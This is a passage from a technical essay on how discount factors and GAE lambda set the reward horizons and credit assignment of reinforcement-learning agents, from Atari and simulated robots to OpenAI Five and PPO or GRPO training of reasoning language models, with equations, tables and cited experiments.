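Discount factors for simulated robots fall in the same narrow range. Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *AdaGamma*, say that standard algorithms fix γ, typically at 0.99 or 0.995. They build on PPO and soft actor-critic (SAC), which rewards varied actions and learns from stored experience. In *Video Prediction Models as Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), the DrQ agent uses 0.99 on the DeepMind Control tasks, in which simulated bodies learn to move. The same paper runs DreamerV3 at 0.995 on those tasks, on Atari and on a simulated robot arm. DreamerV3's own developers used about 0.997, so the same agent can have different discount factors in different papers.

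These horizons are far shorter in seconds than those on Atari, because a controller has to correct a body's balance many times a second. Hopper, the one-legged robot that Pardo and colleagues used in their time-limit experiments, acts about 125 times a second. At that rate, γ = 0.99 gives a horizon of 0.8 seconds, and γ = 0.995 gives 1.6 seconds.

Libraries spread these values through their default settings. *Dopamine* (2018), a research framework for Atari agents, sets γ to 0.99 for Rainbow. A comment in its code credits the settings to Hessel and colleagues, who took that value from DQN (2015). BBF builds on Dopamine but replaces the constant with its own schedule. DI-engine, another open-source library, gives R2D2 a default of 0.997 and lists a range from 0.95 to 0.999. If someone copies 0.99 into a task with a time step of a different length, the horizon is still 100 steps but no longer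 6.7 seconds.

Two methods from 2026 try to adapt the horizon to the situation. Wang and colleagues train a small extra network that outputs a γ between 0.900 and 0.999 for each state. If such a network is rewarded for accurate predictions of future value, it can improve its score just by lowering γ, because γ is part of the target that the critic tries to predict. A lower γ removes the uncertain future from the target, which makes the prediction easier whether or not the future matters. In one comparison method, the learned γ fell to 0.9000, the lowest value allowed, in all three environments they report. AdaGamma instead adjusts γ so that a one-step estimate of value matches a return measured over several steps, computed with a separate reference discount.

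On a simulated humanoid, SAC scored 5,371 with a fixed discount factor and 6,908 with AdaGamma. AdaGamma also raised PPO's score on a navigation task with hazards from 22.6 to 26.3. In a four-week test on a live recommendation system at JD Logistics, a Chinese delivery company, it outperformed ordinary SAC. AdaGamma caps the discount factor at 0.999, which limits the effective horizon to 1,000 steps.

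The other method lengthens the step and leaves γ alone. Dutenhefner, Shehmar and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, work on agents that learn to reach distant goals from recorded data, with no new practice. If k ordinary steps count as one step for discounting, the horizon in ordinary steps becomes k/(1−γ). For an agent that loses one point per counted step until it reaches a goal d ordinary steps away, they approximate the value as

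$$V_k = -\frac{1-\gamma^{\,d/k}}{1-\gamma}.$$

At γ = 0.99 and a distance of 1,000 steps from the goal, moving ten steps closer improves the value by only about 0.0005 when k = 1, which a network's errors can easily hide. When k = 10, the same move improves it by 0.37. Close to the goal, k = 1 gives the larger improvement. At a distance of 20 steps, the same move improves the value by about 8.6 when k = 1 and 1.0 when k = 10.

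Since no single k suits every distance, their method, GITA, learns values for many strides in one network. It then trains the part of the policy that chooses intermediate goals on a combination that gives the most weight to the strides with the clearest advantage. On maze and robot-arm tasks, GITA raised the average success rate by 25 percentage points over HIQL, an earlier method without these longer strides. Raising γ to give the same horizon isn't equivalent to using longer strides. Dutenhefner and colleagues cite earlier work in which rescaling the discount factor alone did not reproduce the benefit of longer steps.

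### The settings side by side

The times below use 15 decisions a second for Atari and 125 for Hopper.

| Agent and task | γ | Step duration | Horizon in steps | Horizon in time | Usual episode limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN (2015) and Rainbow (2017), Atari | 0.99 | 1/15 s | 100 | 6.7 s | 30 min or one life |
| R2D2 and MuZero (2019), Atari | 0.997 | 1/15 s | 333 | 22 s | 30 min |
| DreamerV2 (2020), Atari | 0.995 | 1/15 s | 200 | 13 s | 30 min |
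| Agent57 (2020), Atari | 0.99 to 0.9999 | 1/15 s | 100 to 10,000 | 6.7 s to 11 min | 30 min |
| DreamerV3 (2023), Atari | about 0.997 | 1/15 s | 333 | 22 s | 30 min |
| BBF (2023), Atari | 0.97 rising to 0.997 | 1/15 s | 33 to 333 | 2.2 to 22 s | 30 min |
| AlphaZero and MuZero, board games | 1 | one move | no discounting | no discounting | end of the game |
| PPO on Hopper, Pardo and colleagues | 0.99 | 0.008 s | 100 | 0.8 s | 1.6 or 2.4 s |
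| SAC and PPO with AdaGamma (2026) | 0.900 to 0.999 | depends on task | 10 to 1,000 | depends on task | depends on task |

Except for the board games and a few of Agent57's policies, every horizon whose length in time is known is under half a minute and shorter than the episode limit. On Atari, the limit is about 80 times the discount horizon for MuZero and 270 times for Rainbow. These ratios overstate the gap in games that usually finish early or, for Rainbow, in games where lives are short. OpenAI Five's half-life of 46 seconds is also in the range of seconds to minutes.

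### Same discount factor, different foresight

The table describes training objectives, not how far ahead a trained policy plans, and agents with the same γ can differ greatly in skill. R2D2 and MuZero both used 0.997, yet on Ms. Pac-Man R2D2 scored 42,282 and MuZero 243,401. In a more controlled test, *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* kept the size of MuZero's network and the amount of training but replaced its search-based learning with the kind R2D2 uses. The new agent performed about as well as R2D2, so the difference came from the learning method rather than the discount factor.

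Explicit lookahead can also be much shorter than the discount horizon. MuZero trains its model on sequences of five imagined steps, a third of a second on Atari. DreamerV3 trains its policy on imagined runs of 15 steps, or one second. Both account for later rewards only through a learned value estimate. The discount horizon determines which rewards that estimate should include, but doesn't guarantee that the estimate is accurate for rewards 22 seconds away.

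An agent can benefit from planning without searching when it acts. MuZero still played Atari well when its developers turned off search and let the policy network choose actions directly. They suggest that the network had learned the benefits of search during training. Neither γ nor the number of search steps measures the depth of any planning such a network has learned.

There is some direct evidence that γ affects what a trained network responds to. *Machine versus Human Attention in Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* trained agents with different discount factors on Ms. Pac-Man and Seaquest, mapped which parts of the screen influenced them, and compared the maps with where human players looked. The match was closest at γ = 0.9, a horizon of two thirds of a second. The paper suggests that agents with higher values matched less well because they also respond to objects that matter only later,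 which people hold in memory and glance at less often. If so, a larger γ did make more distant consequences affect what the agents responded to. But an attention map can't show whether an influential object is part of a plan or only a cue for a reflex.

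## Why agents are trained with shorter horizons than their tasks

Designers usually judge an agent by its undiscounted score, even when they trained it with γ below 1. The training and evaluation horizons differ widely on the robot-control benchmarks that run in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* (Tang, Rowland and colleagues, 2021) points out that γ is most often 0.99 there, which gives a discount horizon of 100 steps, while the evaluation adds up rewards over 1,000 steps. Viewed from the first step, the last step's reward has a weight of about 0.00004 in training but counts in full in the score.

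Raising γ to 0.999 would extend the horizon to 1,000 steps. When Tang and colleagues tried this with PPO, the undiscounted score generally fell. An agent can therefore do better over 1,000 steps if its training mostly ignores rewards more than a few hundred steps away. When the goal is an undiscounted score, Wang and colleagues treat a γ below 1 as a way to reduce noise in the estimates by accepting some bias.

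### Noise and error in long returns

Suppose the reward at each step includes random noise with a variance of 1, independent of the noise at other steps. The variance of the discounted return is then

$$1 + \gamma^2 + \gamma^4 + \cdots = \frac{1}{1-\gamma^2},$$

which is about 50 at γ = 0.99. An undiscounted sum over 1,000 steps has a variance of 1,000. If an action raises the next reward by one point, that point is equally large in both sums, but the learner needs about twenty times as many runs to detect it in the undiscounted one. The saving disappears for an action that pays off 500 steps later, because discounting shrinks that benefit to 0.7 per cent of its size.

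In *A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms*, Zhang, Laroche and colleagues (2022) tested how much of the advantage of a low γ comes from reduced noise. They trained PPO on MuJoCo tasks limited to 1,000 steps, let the agent observe the time, and scored it without discounting. They tried γ values of 0.95, 0.97, 0.99, 0.995 and 1, with 30 runs of each. The best value was always below 1.

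In that version of PPO, the critic learned from the rewards through the end of the episode. Zhang and colleagues then made it bootstrap at every step, which gives a less noisy target. This improved the score in four tasks at γ = 1, so noise was part of the problem, but a γ below 1 still worked better.

Bootstrapping has a cost of its own, because the critic learns from its own errors. If every target is too high by ε, the critic's total error e settles where e = ε + γe, which gives

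$$e = \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

An error of 0.1 per step grows to 10 at γ = 0.99 and to 100 at γ = 0.999. An error that is the same in every state wouldn't change which action looks best, but a network's errors differ between states. Errors also build up when an agent plans with a learned model of the environment, because each predicted step starts from the errors of the one before. *HaM-World* (2026) describes a planner that normally looks 6 steps ahead. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps on all four tasks tested, and looking 20 steps ahead instead of 6 lowered the return on three of them by 9 to 86 per cent.

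A long horizon can also make the critic harder to train for reasons other than noise. Zhang and colleagues replaced discounting with a fixed window and trained the critic to predict the plain sum of the next H rewards. When the network learned predictions only for windows up to length H, the best H was usually below 1,024, although the task lasted 1,000 steps. When the network always learned predictions for all 1,024 windows and the policy used only one, H = 1,024 was almost always among the best choices. The two setups differed only in the set of predictions that shaped the network's shared layers, so Zhang and colleagues conclude that the horizon also affects how easily a network learns useful internal features.

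If the horizon is too short, though, the critic's value estimates don't distinguish between distant states. Dutenhefner and colleagues tested this in simulated mazes by varying the stride k, the number of ordinary steps that count as one step for discounting. They trained a separate value network for each stride and checked how closely its ranking of intermediate goals matched real progress through the maze. For a simple rolling ball, the correlation at k = 1 fell to about zero by a distance of 0.4 on their scale, while at k = 8 it was still about 0.5 at a distance of 0.8. Short strides worked better close to the goal, and the best stride rose with distance in every maze, up to 3 for a four-legged robot and 13 for a humanoid.

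One formula gives a best stride of about −d ln γ for a goal d steps away, which places the goal roughly one discount horizon from the agent. With γ = 0.99 and a goal 1,000 steps away, the best stride is about ten steps.

### When a lower γ gives the better policy

A shorter horizon can also keep an agent from overfitting to a small amount of data. Suppose each move to the right in the corridor now carries a 10 per cent chance that the robot gets stuck, which ends the run with no points. Moves to the left are safe. The designers want the highest expected undiscounted score. Going left earns 1 point for certain, while going right earns an average of 2 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.70 points, so left is better.

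The robot has to estimate the risk from five practice moves to the right. With probability 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, it never gets stuck and estimates the risk as zero. Planning with γ = 1, it then calculates an expected score of 2 points for the far delivery and goes right. If it gets stuck at least once, it estimates the risk at 20 per cent or more and goes left. Its true expected score is 0.59 × 0.70 + 0.41 × 1, or about 0.82.

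With γ = 0.9, the robot values the near delivery at 0.90 and the far one at no more than 0.77, even if it estimates the risk as zero. It therefore always goes left and scores 1. The lower γ gives the better policy even though the objective has no discounting.

More data reduces the advantage of a shorter horizon. After fifty practice moves, a robot planning with γ = 1 wrongly goes right only about a quarter of the time. If the true risk were 1 per cent, going right would be worth 1.81 points, but the robot with γ = 0.9 would still go left, no matter how much data it had.

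Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, found the same pattern in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten states and two actions. They gave a planner between 5 and 50 recorded runs of ten random actions each. The planner estimated the rewards and transition probabilities from these runs, then computed the best policy for its estimates at values of γ from 0 to 0.99. They scored each policy in the true environment at γ = 0.99 and repeated the process for 1,000 datasets of each size.

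The best planning γ averaged between 0.4 and 0.65, a discount horizon of less than three steps, although the true objective had a horizon of 100 steps. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every environment. In a second experiment, a planner sampled possible futures from an accurate simulator. The best search depth was again intermediate, and it increased as the planner sampled more futures.

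They explain the result by counting policies. Fix the rewards, let the transition probabilities vary, and count how many policies could be optimal at a given γ. At γ = 0 there is only one (barring ties), the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in each state. The number never falls as γ rises, and near γ = 1 it reaches at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies for an environment of this size. With more candidates, it is more likely that one of them looks best by accident. Their bound on the loss from planning with γ when the true discount factor is γ_e is

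$$R_{\max}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma_e}-\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\ln\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}.$$

Here n is the number of samples for each action in each state, |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, |Π_γ| is the number of candidate policies, and the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. The first term is the difference between the two discount horizons, which falls as γ approaches γ_e. The second term comes from errors in the estimated model. It grows at least as fast as the square of the planning horizon and shrinks with more data. With a perfect model, only the loss from the shorter horizon remains. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari) studies which environments keep that loss small.

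### Discounting as regularization

Statisticians call a deliberate restriction that prevents a model from fitting noise "regularization". Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show that for a bootstrapped critic, lowering γ is exactly equivalent to adding such a restriction. The critic's update is proportional to the gap between its target and its current prediction V(s). For any γ below the true γ_e, that gap can be rewritten as

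$$r+\gamma V(s')-V(s)=\frac{\gamma}{\gamma_e}\left[\frac{\gamma_e}{\gamma}r+\gamma_e V(s')-V(s)-\frac{\gamma_e-\gamma}{\gamma}V(s)\right].$$

The bracket contains an ordinary update at the true discount factor γ_e, with slightly larger rewards and an extra term that pulls each prediction toward zero in proportion to its size, as a penalty of (γ_e − γ)/(2γ) times V(s)² would. Training with a discount factor of 0.9 when the true value is 0.99 therefore amounts to training at 0.99 with rewards 10 per cent larger, a learning rate 9 per cent lower and a penalty of 0.05 times the squared prediction.

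The penalty from a lower γ applies only in states that appear in the data, and rarely visited states get less of it. Amit and colleagues predicted that a lower γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly, and experiments in small grid environments confirmed this. In those environments, a standard penalty on the size of the critic's parameters worked about as well as a lower γ.

One study of MuJoCo tasks limited training to 200,000 steps or fewer, repeated each setting with 20 random seeds, and scored the final policies without discounting on 1,000 new episodes. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99, and with less data, lower values generally did better. Because the results varied widely between tasks, the study recommends tuning γ separately for each environment and amount of data. It also cites schedules that raise γ during training, as both BBF and OpenAI Five did.

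### The factor missing from the policy update

Actor-critic methods, such as PPO and SAC, train a policy (the actor) alongside a critic. In most of their code, γ appears in the critic but not everywhere that the mathematics requires it. The exact gradient of the discounted return from the start of an episode is

$$\nabla_\theta J_\gamma=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t A_t^{\gamma}\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\Big],$$

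where A_t^γ is the advantage computed with discounted rewards. The factor γ^t is there because the discounted objective counts time from the start of the episode. At γ = 0.99, it gives an action at step 500 less than 1 per cent of the weight of the first action.

Programmers usually leave the factor γ^t out of the policy update, so every action has the same weight, but the critic still estimates discounted returns. The resulting update is not the exact gradient of the discounted objective, which requires γ^t, or of the undiscounted objective, which requires an undiscounted critic. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) reviewed eight algorithms in a popular code library, including PPO and SAC. All eight left out the factor, and only one of the original papers mentioned the omission.

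They also prove that the shortened update need not be the gradient of any function. In their example, an agent makes two successive choices and earns a point only if both are correct. Let p and q be the probabilities that the first and second choices are correct, each controlled by its own parameter, and let p′ and q′ be their derivatives with respect to those parameters. The update for the first parameter is γp′q, because the point arrives one step later, and the update for the second is pq′. If these updates were the gradient of a single function, the derivative of the first update with respect to the second parameter would equal the derivative of the second update with respect to the first parameter. These derivatives are γp′q′ and p′q′, which are equal only when γ = 1.

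Another of their examples has a worse outcome. A single parameter sets the probability of action A in every state, and γ is 0. At the first step, A earns 1 point and B loses 1. At the second, A loses 2 points but leads to a reward of 100, while B gains 2 but leads to a loss of 100. Always choosing A is best with or without discounting. But the shortened update gives both steps equal weight and uses only their immediate rewards, so the second step pushes toward B twice as hard as the first pushes toward A. Training makes B ever more probable, and the total score approaches −99, the lowest possible. With γ^t restored, the second step has a weight of zero and the agent learns to choose A.

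In an October 2026 revision, Nota and Thomas clarify that the theorem covers the basic update, not the complete PPO or SAC algorithms, which modify it in other ways. They regard the practical success of methods that omit γ^t as an open question.

Tang and colleagues offer a partial explanation. The undiscounted value of the starting state s₀ can be written as a sum of discounted values along the path:

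$$V_1(s_0)=V_\gamma(s_0)+(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}\big[V_\gamma(s_1)+V_\gamma(s_2)+\cdots\big].$$

A change in the policy affects this sum by changing the discounted value of each state and by changing which states the agent visits. The update without γ^t follows only the first effect, so it is one part of the gradient of the undiscounted score, provided that the episode ends in a true terminal state or the agent can observe the time step. In practice, the agent learns to do well over roughly the next 100 steps from whatever state it is in, including at step 900.

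The same analysis gives a way to move gradually from a low γ toward a higher one by adding correction terms built from values at the low γ. When γ goes from 0.99 to 0.999, each extra term cuts the bound on the remaining error by only 10 per cent and adds noise. Even so, adding the first correction with a small weight generally improved PPO on simulated robots, whereas setting γ directly to 0.999 had made it worse.

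Zhang and colleagues put the missing factor back and scored the agents by discounted return, which the corrected update is supposed to maximize. Ordinary PPO still scored higher than the corrected version in eight of the twelve combinations of simulated body and γ that they tested.

To find out why, Zhang and colleagues gave the network a second policy output that was trained on the later steps but never controlled the robot. This improved the corrected version in all eight cases, and in five it performed about as well as ordinary PPO. The later steps apparently helped by training the layers that both outputs shared. The researchers then reversed the sign of the reward late in each episode, where discounting gave it almost no weight in the score. Ordinary PPO learned from these misleading late steps, and the corrected version beat it by a large margin in ten of the twelve cases.

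### Different horizons in one agent

If the best γ depends on noise and on the quality of the critic, it may differ between states of the same task. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with AdaGamma, a method that learns a γ for each state. On a simulated four-legged robot, the learned γ varied with the body's height and speed. To check that AdaGamma hadn't just found a better fixed γ, they also trained SAC and PPO with γ fixed at the average it had learned. Those agents scored lower than the AdaGamma agents on all three tasks compared.

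In the four-week test at JD Logistics, the policy chose which discount coupons to offer. Wang and colleagues divided about a million users evenly between AdaGamma and standard SAC, and measured the growth in orders that the recommendations produced. Growth was higher with AdaGamma throughout. The share of sales spent on coupons differed by less than 0.1 per cent between the groups, so larger subsidies can't explain the result. However, the test compared AdaGamma only with standard SAC, so a better fixed γ might have done as well.

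An agent can also learn with several discount factors at once, as Agent57 does. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* uses this to reproduce the hyperbolic curve seen in humans and animals. Suppose the risk of ending at each step is constant but unknown, and every γ between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The average weight of a reward t steps away is then

$$\int_0^1 \gamma^t\,d\gamma=\frac{1}{1+t}.$$

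Averaging exponential discount curves with different values of γ, using suitable weights, gives a hyperbola. An agent that has learned values for a range of discount factors can therefore approximate hyperbolic discounting with a weighted sum of those values.

Under hyperbolic weights, an agent's preference can change as time passes. In the original corridor, without the risk of getting stuck, the near delivery is worth 1/2 and the far one 2/10, so the robot goes left. If it had to choose 20 steps before setting off, the values would be 1/22 and 2/30, and it would plan to go right. With a single exponential γ, the extra delay multiplies both values by the same factor, so their order never changes.

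Learning the extra horizons may also help an agent that acts on only one. Tang and colleagues cite this work for the idea that learning at several discount factors could improve a network's internal features. But in Zhang and colleagues' tests, the critic that learned all 1,024 windows and used the longest did only about as well as a bootstrapped critic with γ = 1.

### What a discount factor is evidence of

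When an agent is scored without discounting, a γ of 0.99 is mainly evidence that learning worked at that value, or that somebody copied a default that had worked before. The best γ can rise just because the agent has more data, and a γ that varies by state can be lower when a simulated robot's body is at a particular height. Neither change reflects how much the designers care about delay. The setting would be better evidence of their preferences if they also reported discounted scores, or had derived γ from an interest rate or a known risk of failure.

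We can infer somewhat more about an agent from a γ of 0.99, because a reward 1,000 steps away had almost no direct effect on how actions were evaluated during training. But this doesn't show that the agent values later rewards less. In standard PPO or SAC, the policy network doesn't take γ as an input, and the usual update doesn't follow the gradient of the discounted objective. The one-legged robot that hopped for two hours was also trained with a γ of 0.99.

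## How far back a reward changes earlier actions

The discount factor sets how much a late reward should count, but it doesn't guarantee that training connects the reward to the actions that led to it. That depends on the credit horizon, which is how far back from a reward the learning algorithm can change the probability of earlier actions. Engineers control it mainly by setting a second number between 0 and 1, λ (lambda), and deciding whether to train a critic.

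### Observed rewards and predicted ones

A learner can judge an action by the rewards that actually followed it or by the critic's prediction of them. An n-step return combines the two. It adds up the next n observed rewards and uses the critic's prediction for everything after that. Subtracting the critic's prediction for the starting state gives an estimate of the advantage:

$$\hat A_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n}) - V(s_t).$$

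A larger n relies less on the critic but lets in more noise from later actions and chance.

Generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, analysed and tested on simulated robots, averages over all values of n. The n-step estimate gets a weight of (1−λ)λⁿ⁻¹, so the average n is 1/(1−λ), or 20 steps at λ = 0.95. The weighted average simplifies to

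$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k\, \delta_{t+k}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

Each δ measures how much better one step turned out than the critic had predicted. At λ = 0, only the first δ counts. At λ = 1, the intermediate predictions cancel, which leaves the observed return minus V(s_t). Collecting the terms separates the observed rewards from the predictions:

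$$\hat A_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^k r_{t+k} \;+\; \gamma(1-\lambda)\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} (\gamma\lambda)^{k-1} V(s_{t+k}) \;-\; V(s_t).$$

An observed reward counts toward an action k steps earlier with weight (γλ)ᵏ, compared with γᵏ in the objective. With γ = 0.99 and λ = 0.95, the weights on observed rewards add up to 1/(1−γλ), or about 17 steps, while the discount horizon is 100 steps, so the rest of the discounted return has to come from the critic's value estimates.

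A reward can change earlier actions over many updates. Suppose the corridor robot walks right from square 3 to the far end, with γ = 0.95 and a critic that still predicts 0 everywhere. The first move gets an advantage of 1.26 at λ = 1 and 0.0025 at λ = 0.5. At λ = 0 it gets nothing, because only the last move is better than predicted. But that last move also raises the critic's prediction for square 12 to 2 points, so on the next run at λ = 0, the move from square 11 to square 12 gets an advantage of 1.9. If the robot keeps walking right and the critic adopts each new target in full, the value moves back one square per run, and the first move gets an advantage of 1.26 on the tenth run.

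With a perfect critic, an action's whole effect on the future would appear immediately as a change in the predicted return. Schulman and colleagues use this to explain how λ differs from γ. Setting λ below 1 distorts the estimate of the undiscounted objective only where the critic is wrong, whereas setting γ below 1 distorts it even with a perfect critic. A low λ therefore doesn't give early rewards more weight in the objective, but it makes learning about late ones depend on the critic's accuracy.

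In experiments by Schulman and colleagues, the best λ was usually lower than the best γ. A simulated two-legged robot learned to walk best with γ between 0.99 and 0.995 and λ between 0.96 and 0.99. At γ = 0.995 and λ = 0.96, with steps of a hundredth of a second, observed rewards reach back about 0.2 seconds, while the discount horizon is 2 seconds. Setting λ to 0 worked poorly because the critic's errors had too much influence. Schulman and colleagues consider such errors more harmful than noise because more data averages out noise, but a biased learner may still end up with a bad policy.

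### One game system, several horizons

These limits can be far apart in a single agent, as they were in OpenAI Five, which beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 in 2019. It learned with PPO and GAE at λ = 0.95. The figures below come from Berner and colleagues and from *Long-Term Planning and Situational Awareness in OpenAI Five* (Raiman, Zhang and Wolski, 2019), a search for signs of plans in the network's internal state.

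| Quantity | Steps | Game time |
|---|---|---|
| One action | 1 | 0.133 s |
| Backpropagation through the network's memory | 16 | 2.1 s |
| Reach of observed rewards, 1/(1−γλ) | about 20 | 2.7 s |
| Piece of a game sent for training | 256 | 34 s |
| Discount horizon, start of training | 450 | 1 min |
| Discount horizon, end of training | 6,300 | 14 min |
| Typical game | about 20,000 | 40 to 45 min |

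The 16-step limit concerns memory. OpenAI Five uses a recurrent network, which passes an internal state from each step to the next. Backpropagation through time trains such a network by working backward through these states to find how each earlier computation contributed to a later error. Truncated backpropagation stops after a fixed number of steps and treats the state before that point as a constant.

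Early actions still receive credit under this truncation, because GAE calculates their advantages separately, but the truncation limits what the network can learn to remember. If an enemy disappears into the forest and that matters a minute later, no error signal runs back from the later moment to the computation that stored the sighting. The state can still hold information for more than 16 steps during play, and if the network learns to store a kind of fact because it helps within two seconds, storing it may also help minutes later. Raiman and colleagues point out that the system learned to play hour-long games even though its backpropagation covered only 2.1 seconds.

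The 34-second pieces, each 256 steps long, give up a little direct credit to keep the training data recent. At first, the machines that played the games sent data only after a game ended. A game could take up to two hours, so by the time training used the data, the network had changed thousands of times, and the resulting updates were often useless or harmful. Shorter pieces lose little direct credit because, at λ = 0.95, an observed reward has a weight of only about 0.000002 after 256 steps.

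A reward further away can affect an action only through predictions. For example, a separate output of the network is trained to predict the probability of winning. In the last piece of a game, the training target is the actual result. In every earlier piece, the target is the network's own prediction at the end of that piece. A 45-minute game has about 79 pieces, so the result has to pass through nearly 80 predictions to reach the opening. Berner and colleagues report that the predictions still became fairly accurate. They trained the critic in a similar way.

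Berner and colleagues tested whether OpenAI Five could use long discount horizons. They took a skilled version trained with a horizon of three minutes (γ = 0.9993) and resumed its training at several horizons, keeping one run at three minutes for comparison. They then measured how often each new version beat the original. The win rate rose with the horizon up to the longest they tested, 6 to 12 minutes, with diminishing returns at the high end. They conclude that their training could assign credit accurately over those times. On simulated robots, by contrast, raising γ from 0.99 to 0.999 had generally lowered PPO's scores. OpenAI Five's batches of roughly one to three million steps probably helped it use longer horizons by averaging out more of the noise.

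A longer horizon improved play in the experiment, but there is more than one explanation. OpenAI Five also earned rewards during the game, such as for kills and collecting resources. Raiman and colleagues write that a high γ shifts weight from these short-term gains toward destroying towers and winning. An agent could benefit from this shift if its critic learned only that a team with more towers tends to win, without having to trace a particular action to a consequence twelve minutes later.

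Beating the final system also didn't require the longest horizon. Berner and colleagues trained a second agent from scratch with a horizon of three minutes, later raised to six, and it won more than 98 per cent of its games against OpenAI Five. They therefore list the original system's increase from 6 to 14 minutes among changes that were "ultimately not important". The second agent had other advantages, including a game environment that stayed the same throughout training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the horizon.

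### When the reward comes after thousands of tokens

In language-model training, γ is usually 1, so λ alone determines how quickly the weight of an observed reward falls for earlier tokens. The common setting of λ = 0.95 comes from work on simulated robots and video games, where rewards arrive throughout the task. A language model typically gets one reward, at the end of its answer. At λ = 0.95, that reward has a weight of 0.006 for a token 100 tokens earlier and about 5 × 10⁻²³ for one 1,000 tokens earlier. A model that reasons at length before answering can write several thousand tokens.

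In *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025) studied PPO in this situation by training a model with 32 billion parameters on problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard high-school competition. Soon after training began, the model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. The researchers traced the failure to two faults in the critic.

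One fault came from starting the critic as a copy of the reward model, as engineers commonly do. The reward model is trained to score finished answers and tends to give unfinished ones low scores, so the critic's predictions rise as the answer gets longer, and each new token looks better than expected. GAE adds up these false improvements over the tokens that follow. If the prediction rises by c per token, an early token's advantage is too high by up to 20c at λ = 0.95, while the error is smaller for a token near the end because fewer tokens follow it. Training then favoured early tokens over late ones, and the answers got shorter.

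The other fault was that the reward decayed. Ordinary PPO uses the same λ for the critic's training targets as for the advantages, so at λ = 0.95 the final result had almost no direct effect on the critic's predictions for early tokens. Those predictions depended instead on its predictions for later tokens, which were also biased.

Yuan and colleagues call their remedy VC-PPO, for value-calibrated PPO. They first hold the policy fixed and train the critic on its answers until the critic's predictions are reasonably accurate. They then set λ to 1 for the critic and 0.95 for the policy. At λ = 1, the critic learns directly from the final result at every token, even the earliest. This adds noise, but the noise is manageable because each answer gets one bounded score instead of a long sum of rewards. The direct effect of a reward on the policy can then stay limited to nearby earlier tokens. If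 a line of reasoning makes a right answer more likely, the critic's prediction rises within a few tokens, and nearby tokens get the credit long before the answer ends.

With a limit of 8,000 tokens, plain PPO solved 5.6 per cent of the AIME problems on a single attempt, VC-PPO solved 41.9 per cent, and GRPO, a method without a critic, solved 35.8 per cent. With 16,000 tokens, VC-PPO reached about 49 per cent and GRPO 38.9 per cent. When Yuan and colleagues varied the policy's λ and kept the critic's at 1, the score was 34.3 at λ = 0.9, 41.3 at 0.95, 41.9 at 0.99 and 29.4 at 1. Even with a critic trained on full results, the policy learned better when its λ was below 1, which filtered out some of the noise.

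*VAPO* (2025), a later method from the same company, ByteDance, makes the policy's λ depend on the length L of the answer:

$$\lambda = 1 - \frac{1}{0.05\,L}.$$

The reach 1/(1−λ) is then always 5 per cent of the answer's length, so λ is 0.8 for an answer of 100 tokens, 0.98 for 1,000 and 0.998 for 10,000. In a 10,000-token answer, the final reward has a weight of about 0.37 for a token 500 tokens before the end, compared with less than 10⁻¹¹ under a fixed λ of 0.95. For the first token, the weight is still only about 2 × 10⁻⁹. The method makes the critic's task easier, but an early token's credit still depends on the critic.

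On the 2024 AIME problems, plain PPO scored 5 and VAPO scored 60. DAPO, a critic-free method developed from GRPO, scored 50. VAPO makes seven changes to PPO, and its developers removed them one at a time. The score fell to 11 without the critic's initial training, to 33 without separate λ values for critic and policy, and to 45 without the adjustment for length. Better credit assignment may not account for VAPO's whole lead over DAPO, because some of VAPO's other changes have little to do with credit assignment. For example, removing an extra loss that trains the model to imitate its own correct answers lowered the score by about 6 points.

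Other groups found a simpler remedy by setting λ to 1 for both critic and policy. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that on MATH, a set of mathematics problems, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at λ = 0.95 but nearly as well at λ = 1. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, describes two projects, Open-Reasoner-Zero and Logic-RL, that ran PPO successfully with both γ and λ at 1. These findings are compatible with those of Yuan and colleagues. Training the critic on full results seems to matter most, and a policy λ slightly below 1 can help further once the critic is good.

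### The same credit for every token

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) trains without a critic, so it avoids the errors a bad critic would introduce. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the critic. The critic is usually about as large as the model itself, so it adds greatly to the memory and computation needed for training. It is also hard to make the critic accurate at every token when only the last token earns a reward. *DeepSeek-R1* adds that a model reasoning at length often revises or contradicts what it wrote earlier, which makes the final result even harder to predict from a partial answer.

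GRPO instead has the model write a group of answers to the same question and compares their rewards. The advantage of answer i is

$$\hat A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\ldots,R_G)},$$

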